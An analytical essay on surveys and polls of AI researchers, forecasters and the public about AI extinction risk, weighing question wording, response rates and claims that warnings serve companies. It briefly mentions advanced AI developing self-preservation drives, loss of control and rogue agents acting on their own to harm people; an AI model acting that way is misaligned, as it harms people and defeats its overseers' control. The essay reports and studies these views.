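The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Five answers of 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%, for example, have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

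AI Impacts ran the next wave in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 responses, a response rate of about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general wording, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

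The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points, so opinion may not have changed much. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a few changed answers can double the median. For example, if 49 people in 100 say 10% or more and the other 51 say 5% or less, the median is at most 5%, but it becomes 10% if two of the 51 change their answer to 10%. The respondents answered about 19 months before the Hugging Face break-in, so the rise can't be a reaction to the events of 2026.

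AI researchers' forecasts have also moved earlier. AI Impacts asks them when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The typical answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest one. Researchers were divided on the pace of development. When asked which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

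### Objections to the question

The survey question about extinction also covers human disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* says that headlines in January 2024 reported the 2023 result as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, and argues that the survey may have leaned towards alarm. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she asked about disempowerment because she is interested in anything that amounts to the end of humanity, even if some people survive it. She concedes that the answers don't show how much of the 5% is literal extinction, though she has some evidence that the share is low.

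The answers are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together, yet the median and mean probabilities were higher when the question specified loss of control. Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. The inconsistency is worse in the answers about timing. In the latest wave, researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2042, but a 50% chance of every occupation being automated only by 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so it is hard to see why automating them should take another 56 years. Grace accepts that such predictions are unreliable.

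People may also say 5% when they mean something far smaller. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute gave one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. Grace points out that someone who really thinks the chance is 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers. Her point about rounding is good, but it assumes that people have a number in mind before they see the question, and Karger's result suggests that many of them make one up on the spot.

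O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all. They say that the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as though they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that a single number hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Grace answers that people had often claimed nobody working in AI was worried, and the survey showed this was false. This supports the modest conclusion that many researchers are not confident AI will be safe, but it doesn't show that 5% or 10% is a good estimate of the danger.

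Agreement from AI systems doesn't strengthen the researchers' estimates, because the models learned from text that presumably includes these surveys and years of argument about them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports asking 241 models from 33 developers the same question. Their median answer was 10.0%, and their answers were much closer together than the researchers' were.

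### Who replies

With response rates of 10 to 15%, the results could mostly reflect people who were already worried. Grace's best evidence against this is that the median in 2023 was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of machines smarter than humans. Only about 10% of respondents said the subject was a particular interest of theirs. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit over the questions on extinction.

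This makes it unlikely that strongly worried researchers produced the 5%. It is harder to rule out that researchers who think the subject is silly chose not to reply. They would have had to guess the topic from a vague invitation, though some know Grace's name or remember an earlier wave. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Other gaps in the sample lower the estimate. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply in 2023, and those who did reply gave higher risks than average.

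### What worries researchers most

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked survey respondents, among other things, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. They sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories, putting some answers into two or three.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
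| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The 3.4% figure for existential risk has become the survey's most quoted result. It is low, but no worry was common, and even malicious use appeared in only about one answer in ten. The categories are also narrow. Adding alignment, disempowerment, advanced AI and unspecified safety fears to existential risk would bring the total to at most 12%. But combining other categories would raise their totals too. O'Donovan and colleagues count nearly 25% of answers as concerns about how people use AI, whether maliciously, wrongly, too much or without thinking.

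Researchers in companies gave much the same answers as those in universities. They were somewhat more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%), and more of them thought the public worries too much about AI's risks. The paper reports no significant difference between the two groups on existential risk. But the company group includes researchers at any firm whose staff publish papers about AI, so the result is weak evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI. Answers varied more with researchers' beliefs about AGI than with where they worked. About 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Those who thought it inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so expecting AGI does not always make people cautious.

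Researchers were much more positive about AI than the British public was in an official 2023 survey. Only 9% of researchers thought its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Yet when both groups chose harms from a list, they had the same top three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found a similar pattern. A third of the AI practitioners it covers took a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with a tenth of the public, and false information was among the most pressing concerns.

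Grace has criticised the London survey in turn, giving its response rate as 4%, while the London team gives 7.6%. Both figures are correct. The team wrote to 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey, but it used only 4,260 responses (4.3%). AI Impacts' 15% response rate in 2023 also includes everyone who answered any question, so 7.6% is the fairer comparison, though it is still only about half of AI Impacts' rate.

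### Estimating a risk and ranking it

The two surveys seem to contradict each other. Karanam, a member of the London team, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with the subtitle "Our survey suggests not". But the survey asked about people's greatest worry, and someone can be concerned about a danger that isn't their greatest worry.

A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI eventually causes extinction and be almost certain that it will fill the next few elections with convincing lies. She would answer 5% if AI Impacts asked her for a probability, and misinformation if O'Donovan asked what worries her most. These answers are consistent. If every researcher were like her, the first survey would report a median of 5% and the second would report that nobody named existential risk. Similarly, an American's lifetime chance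 of dying in a car crash is about 1%, but few Americans would name it as their main worry.

Her answers are still odd, because her 5% estimate implies 400 million expected deaths, more than any plausible amount of election misinformation would cause. She may care more about harms that are likely, close at hand or connected with her own work. Or she may have given the 5% only because she was asked, without really believing it. Neither survey can show which explanation is right, and the second would make the AI Impacts figures less reliable.

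AI Impacts has asked the same group of researchers how likely AI is to cause extinction and how much concern specific problems deserve. In the latest wave, half of them gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar. Asked about possible problems over the next 30 years, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also gives figures of roughly 70% for dangerous groups obtaining tools such as engineered viruses, so researchers in general seem more worried about misuse than about loss of control.

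The 46% were answering a prompted question, which named the danger for them, while the 3.4% were answering an unprompted one and thought of the danger themselves and put it first. A prompted question measures how many people accept a worry once they hear it, which is usually far more than would have raised it.

In October 2026, after a month of alarming news, Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers and found the same split. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that about 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Most still saw the main dangers in how people use AI and how its spread affects society. Almost 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, slightly more than the 34% who preferred a slower pace in December 2024,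 but in a sample this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Does knowing more about safety make people worry?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. It asked how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety and how far they agreed with nine statements. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

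Respondents fell into two groups. One sees AI as a tool that its users can control and switch off. The other expects advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The first group knew less about safety research. Across both groups, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term is the usual name for Bostrom and Omohundro's argument that power is useful for almost any goal.

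Field concludes that safety researchers should start by explaining their basic ideas better. That would help if ignorance causes the lack of concern. But the causation could run the other way, because people who find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it than people who think it is nonsense. The link is also not evidence that the danger is real, since people who know the vocabulary of astrology are more likely to believe in it too.

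A third possibility is that both the knowledge and the concern come from belonging to the same community. Most of Field's safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which selects people who care about these risks and then teaches them the terms. Probably only seven of them answered, since every average he gives for the group is a whole number of sevenths, to within rounding. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. In a sample this small, including even seven such people strengthens the correlation between knowledge and concern.

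The AI Impacts data suggest that learning more about the arguments has at most a modest effect on concern. Researchers who had hardly thought about machines smarter than humans gave the same median risk in 2023 as the whole sample. Thinking about a subject is not the same as knowing its literature, but one would expect a bigger difference if the arguments were as persuasive as Field hopes. His most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, so a sceptic could equally argue that studying more engineering would reduce their concern.

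### Experts and forecasters

Experts on AI are not necessarily good at predicting what it will do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists in various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The participants estimated the chance of several disasters by 2100 and tried to persuade one another.

| Event by 2100 | AI experts, median | Superforecasters, median |
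|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' figure for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', but individual answers varied far more. Excluding a few people who answered zero, the middle 90% of estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%.

Months of discussion had hardly brought the groups' views closer, so the institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. They spent eight weeks reading, talking and looking for events that would change their minds. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was still about 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The two sides were closer about the distant future, as both thought AI might well do terrible damage within a thousand years, but the sceptics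 expected powerful AI to arrive later and society to have more time to respond.

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two, and a forecast about 2100 cannot be checked for decades. In 2025 the institute compared the tournament's early forecasts with what had happened. The experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated progress in AI. People who did well on these early questions were not consistently more or less worried about extinction. Neither the superforecasters' record nor the experts' knowledge is therefore much reason to prefer one group's estimate of extinction risk (0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for experts) over the other's.

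Superforecasters sometimes give higher probabilities than experts for smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey, conducted between May and June 2026, on the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%. The tournament used different panels and dates, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But superforecasters clearly think AI could do serious harm, and much of their disagreement with experts is about how likely a serious accident or attack is to escalate until it kills everyone.

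## What the public fears

When pollsters ask Americans directly whether AI might destroy humanity, a majority usually say yes. Far fewer mention the danger unprompted, and very few rank AI among the issues that matter most to them.

### Asking directly about extinction

In a poll Politico commissioned days after Coxon's resignation, the London firm Public First questioned 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. That total comprised 17% who thought it "almost certain", 20% who saw a "significant" risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Kamala Harris's 2024 voters were more worried than Donald Trump's, by 70% to 60%.

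When the same people then chose between two policies, 48% thought AI was already "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) adds that 22% did not know. Only 16% of Trump voters and 13% of Harris voters gave that answer, so it must have been more common among people who backed neither. Many of them had probably not thought much about the question.

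Quinnipiac University Poll surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the survey, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 25% were not concerned.

Two earlier polls produced lower figures. In a YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). When the magazine The Argument polled registered voters the following spring, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

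| Pollster and date | Sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | There is at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
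| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

These figures differ by up to 46 points. Sampling error of two to four points cannot explain that, and opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a year.

### How the question changes the answer

Most of the spread between the polls makes sense because they asked different questions. Someone who agrees with Hinton that the chance of extinction is about 10% would presumably tell The Argument that extinction was not likely. The same person could tell Public First that the risk was significant, since 10% is a lot for an event that kills everyone, and tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned.

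The gap between 27% and 53% is harder to explain, because both pollsters asked what was likely. Registered voters differ from adults in general, and some people may take "destroy humanity" to include the collapse of civilisation. The pollsters may also have offered different answer options.

Setting a time limit in the question greatly affects how many people say AI is likely to cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that often studies opinion about extreme risks, surveyed 2,444 American adults in April 2023. It estimated that 9% of the population thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. A YouGov poll from about the same time set no time limit, and 44% of respondents called extinction somewhat or very likely.

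"Concern" is also ambiguous. People who say they are very concerned about extinction may mean that they think it is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they often worry about it. Rethink Priorities therefore asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects of any kind, and an estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all.

Small changes in how pollsters describe AI or in the answer options they offer can reverse a result. In January 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that only 9% of Americans expected more good than harm from it, while 41% expected more harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities left out that description and offered more gradations of good and harm. It found that 48% expected more good and 31% more harm. A change in opinion over those three months could explain only a little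 of the difference.

People also tend to agree with the statements pollsters give them. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that majorities agreed with both hopeful and fearful statements about AI. Those opinions are compatible, but a headline based on only one would be misleading.

Support for a pause depends on the other options a poll offers. In Public First's poll for Politico, people could choose between pausing and continuing, and 48% chose to pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, 47% wanted them to slow down, 14% wanted the present pace and 5% a faster one, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report. Some of those who chose a pause in the Politico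 poll would probably have preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, also reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

### What people name for themselves

The questions discussed so far all named the danger, but Rethink Priorities used an open question. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, it asked 1,452 adults in Britain to write down three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". The researchers sorted the answers into categories and weighted them to represent the adult population.

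YouGov had asked the British a similar question in 2023, but had given them a list and let them pick up to three causes.

| Cause of extinction | In people's own words, 2024 | From YouGov's list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

AI's share nearly doubled when people chose causes from a list instead of naming their own. The rise is striking because most people who named their own causes gave three, while YouGov's respondents, who used the list, seem to have picked about two on average. With fewer answers per person, every cause's share should have fallen, as climate change's did.

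Rethink Priorities offers two possible explanations. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until they see it written down, when it strikes them as plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out because it sounds silly. The organisation's American survey provides a little evidence against the second explanation. Rethink Priorities asked people to guess how many of their fellow citizens thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, on the theory that people are franker about others than about themselves. The median guess was 13%, slightly above the 9% who said they held that view. One might expect a bigger gap if many people were hiding their fear, though people could also be bad at guessing.

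Other countries' results are similar. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, asked Americans and the Dutch the same kind of open question, and about 7% of the Americans and about 11% of the Dutch named AI. In the American survey of 2023, only 4% chose AI from a short list as the most likely cause of extinction, while 42% chose nuclear war.

All these surveys are at least two years old, and AI has been in the news far more since, so the share of Britons who would name AI unprompted may now be well above 9%. But respondents were partly prompted, because they were asked what might cause human extinction. If they were asked only what worried them about the future, presumably fewer than 9% would write that AI might kill everyone.

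### Did the news of September change anyone's mind?

SmarterArticles claims that September's warnings "did move the numbers", citing the Politico poll. But Public First had no earlier answers to the same question to compare with its 63%. The nearest earlier figure, YouGov's 53%, came from a different question with a different scale.

Quinnipiac did repeat one question, on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that 44% expected more harm in 2025 and 55% in March 2026. By late September, after weeks of warnings about extinction, the share was 53%. Opinion of AI had clearly soured before the warnings.

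Views on the pace of development were also fairly steady. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The figure was 64% in an Associated Press-NORC poll published in October, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The two polls are not quite comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while almost everyone in the October poll gave a definite answer.

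Democrats and Republicans may have come to disagree more about the pace of AI. In a YouGov (2026) poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the October poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans thought so. Trump dismissed the extinction warnings between the two polls, which might have reassured some of his supporters. Different pollsters ran the surveys, so the change could also come from their methods.

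These results don't rule out an effect on fears of extinction. Someone can become more afraid of a distant catastrophe without changing their opinion of AI in daily life, and many people already thought AI was moving too fast before September. To measure the effect, a pollster would have had to ask the same question about extinction in both August and October.

### Jobs, privacy and electricity bills

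Americans' everyday worries about AI include privacy and jobs. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports an April Fox News poll in which 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped. For job creation in the United States, the figures were 56% and 21%. Voters were less negative about AI's effect on the national economy (42% to 27%), and only slightly more thought it hurt people's daily lives than thought it helped.

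In the March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, and the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. Concern about false information is almost as common, at 66% of adults in a 2024 Pew study cited in TechYes' *Pew research ai chatbot usage advancing too quickly* (2026). Researchers and the British public also rank false information among the top harms.

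The data centres that run AI have become a local issue. In the March poll, 65% of Americans opposed building one in their community, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026). The most common reason was the cost of electricity, which 72% cited, followed by water use at 64%.

In the October poll, people rated a list of government priorities. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. When loss of control is on the list, people therefore rate it about as highly as jobs. It is much less clear what they have in mind, because "human control" could mean preventing an AI takeover or having a person rather than a program decide who gets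 a loan.

Three people whom the Associated Press interviewed about the October poll each described more than one worry. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, worried most about job losses, including his own, and imagined driverless lorries running day and night. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill people, and said he could do nothing about where AI was heading. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah who uses AI to prepare lessons, was most concerned about children and privacy. Kelly Opp, a retirement-age Republican in New Mexico, feared that people would lose personal contact and grow lazy, but the speed of development did not bother her. Theusch would name jobs if a pollster asked for his main worry, but he might well also say he was concerned about extinction if asked about it directly.

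### People using AI, and the people who run the companies

In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents. When CBS News let people express both fears, most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but an even larger share worried that people would use the models to do harm. AI researchers also tend to worry more about people misusing AI.

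Quinnipiac made people choose one answer, so the 52% may also fear rogue agents. Perhaps more surprisingly, a third of the public put AI agents first, even though terrorists, criminals and hostile governments are much more familiar. But the poll came two months after the Hugging Face break-in, so rogue agents had been in the news.

Most Americans have little trust in AI companies or in the government's ability to regulate AI. In the same poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much" and only 3% had a lot. In Pew's February survey, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*.

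The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, though many of them must also doubt that it would regulate AI well. That may be why independent standards are so popular. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making companies meet them, even if this slowed development, and 9% were against.

People who distrust AI companies do not necessarily dismiss their warnings, since they can believe that an executive is sincerely frightened and still not trust him to act on that fear. About half of the respondents in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while another 26% thought the leaders were trying to make their products look more powerful or important.

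### Does the concern affect what people do?

Americans are using AI more, even as they grow more suspicious of it. The share who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, according to AInauten's *Two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), which summarises Pew's survey of 5,119 adults. Among people under 30, 66% use chatbots and 48% expect AI to have a negative effect on society. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that between April and November 2025, the share of adults who used AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21%, and the share who never did fell from 51% to 38%.

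These figures all predate September 2026, so they cannot show whether the warnings discouraged anyone from using AI. They are also a poor test of whether people's fears are sincere, because a person who stops asking a chatbot to write emails loses something useful and barely reduces the risk of extinction. People who fear climate change still drive to work for the same reason.

Voting should be a better test, since elections can change policy. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought that AI would probably make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters placed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction and still left AI out of their top two, which leaves about 2% who expected it and ranked AI there. That is about 7% of those who expected extinction (2 out of 27), compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding makes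 both figures rough, but expecting extinction seems to have made very little difference to how voters ranked AI.

According to Jain's headline, this means people don't care about AI, but they could choose only two issues, and someone struggling with rent and medical bills may have left AI out even if it worried them. Voters also have little reason to choose a candidate based on AI if both parties look equally bad on it. In the October poll, about four in ten trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Data centres, by contrast, had become prominent in several major races before the midterm elections.

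SmarterArticles finds few other signs of commitment. About 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta on 28 February 2026, in what the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest yet about AI safety. The blog also points out that AI was missing from Gallup's March survey of what worries Americans, where healthcare came first. That is weak evidence of indifference, because AI was not among the 16 topics Gallup asked about.

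It is still unknown whether people would give something up to delay AI. The 86% who want safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" may not be making a sacrifice, because most Americans already think development is too fast and would see slower progress as a benefit. El Balad reports that 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents would put safety ahead of leading in innovation, and that 69% thought it important to keep competing with China. Quinnipiac did not ask them to choose between slowing down and keeping up with China.

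Polls would measure support for a delay better if they asked what people would give up for it. Suppose that a year's delay reduced each person's chance of being killed by AI by one percentage point. People who valued their own lives at $1 million, a low figure, should be willing to pay up to $10,000 for that delay. Pollsters could ask whether people would accept an extra $500 in tax, or wait a year longer for a new cancer drug. If support fell from 86% to 20%, the present figures would mostly reflect that respondents were not asked to give anything up.

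### An hour at Harvard

One small study looked at whether hearing the case for extinction risk at length changes people's views. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard University by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for about 35 more before taking questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

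For their main question, Kestin and Soares used the general question about extinction or permanent disempowerment from the AI Impacts survey of researchers. They added an instruction to assume that companies proceed "largely unimpeded", and gave people seven ranges to choose from.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median range | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean, using the middle of each range | 50.5% | 56.9% |
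| Agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |

The median makes the change look bigger than it was. Most of the audience, 54 people, did not change their answer, while 29 moved up and six moved down. If upward and downward moves had been equally likely, at least 29 of the 35 changes would have been upward only about once in 17,000 such events, so the shift was almost certainly not due to chance.

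People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 in that group raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 percentage points. The average rise was three points among the 32 who had heard a great deal about it. Of the ten who considered themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could engage better with the counterarguments, but two people are too few to show that. Experts had presumably also heard Soares's arguments before, so they had less reason to change their estimates.

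The audience was very different from the general public. They had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book with an alarming title, and half of them already put the risk at around 50% or higher. The priority question used the Center for AI Safety's 2023 sentence word for word. In a national poll of 1,001 voters in July 2023, 70% agreed with that sentence, compared with about 40% in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates.

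The design has other weaknesses, several of which Kestin and Soares acknowledge. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if they were the least impressed, leaving them out exaggerates the effect. No comparison group heard a sceptic instead. Soares was also evaluating his own talk, so he had an interest in the result.

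Despite these problems, the newcomers' answers are a reason to be cautious about polls. An hour of discussion moved their average estimate by 12 points, which suggests that they did not hold their original views very firmly. Most people who answer national polls have probably thought about the subject even less than the newcomers had. Kestin and Soares surveyed people only on the night, so nobody knows whether the change lasted.

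## The criticism that extinction warnings serve the companies and hide present harms

In the Politico poll, about a quarter of Americans thought that AI leaders warn of extinction to make their products look more powerful or important. Academics and campaigners have made the same charge since 2023. They say extinction warnings are good for business because they advertise AI's power, present the companies as its proper guardians, and encourage rules that large firms can meet more easily than newcomers. Many also argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming, even if the speakers are sincere.

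The two charges need different evidence. A sincere warning could still distract legislators, and a cynical one might distract nobody.

### The tobacco comparison

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes the best case about the companies' motives. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making. He recalls that in December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met in New York because they feared new scientific findings would lead the government to curb smoking. They decided to ask for more evidence instead of attacking the findings directly, and other industries later copied them. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies have found a new defence, which is to point to a future danger so large that present harms look small beside it, and to suggest that only they can control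 it. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe.

Most of Kayser-Bril's evidence is about timing. Official documents on AI risk from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention the collapse of society. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination and deepfakes. Two open letters followed, about losing control of AI and about extinction. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had written for themselves. A few months after that, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. Kayser-Bril thinks executives are more likely to have seen how well the story worked and kept telling it than to have conspired.

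Other critics explain how extinction warnings could benefit AI companies. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said in Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’* that the 2023 statement made the technology look far more powerful than it is. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the same university, wrote in Undark that "doomsaying is great marketing", because it makes businesses fear falling behind competitors who use AI and governments fear falling behind China. He also thought a distant threat would be cheap to address, through vague white papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories, whereas reducing bias or job losses takes staff and money. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* adds that nobody can disprove a threat that has not happened yet.

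A simpler explanation for the timing is that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made politicians, researchers and executives all pay more attention to AI at once. Kayser-Bril also criticises executives who signed the first letter, which asked for a pause, and then did not pause. That criticism fits Musk, who started an AI company in the same year as the letter, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind never signed it. The final AI Act gave the makers of the most capable models extra duties to assess "systemic" risks, so if the companies hoped that talk of catastrophe would spare them regulation, it partly backfired.

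The tobacco comparison does suggest a good way to test whether AI executives believe their own warnings. Lawsuits eventually forced the cigarette companies to release internal papers showing that executives had privately accepted dangers they disputed in public. The AI equivalent would be internal papers in which executives who warn of extinction call the risk nonsense, and none seem to have come out.

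### Early statements and private letters

Several founders expressed these fears before they had a product to sell. Shane Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". He had co-founded DeepMind a year earlier, so he did already have a company that needed investors. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

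Emails made public during Musk's legal fight with OpenAI are broadly consistent with this. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, wrote that the organisation should share less of its research as powerful AI got closer, because an unscrupulous group might use it to build something unsafe. He added that openness was still useful for recruiting. The emails suggest the founders were sincere about the danger, but they also show that OpenAI chose a public position partly for its own advantage.

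The biggest sellers of AI have mostly not given extinction warnings, though one would expect them to if warnings helped sales. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI showing up, and in 2018 Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Zuckerberg apparently thought the warnings were bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook were putting the world at risk.

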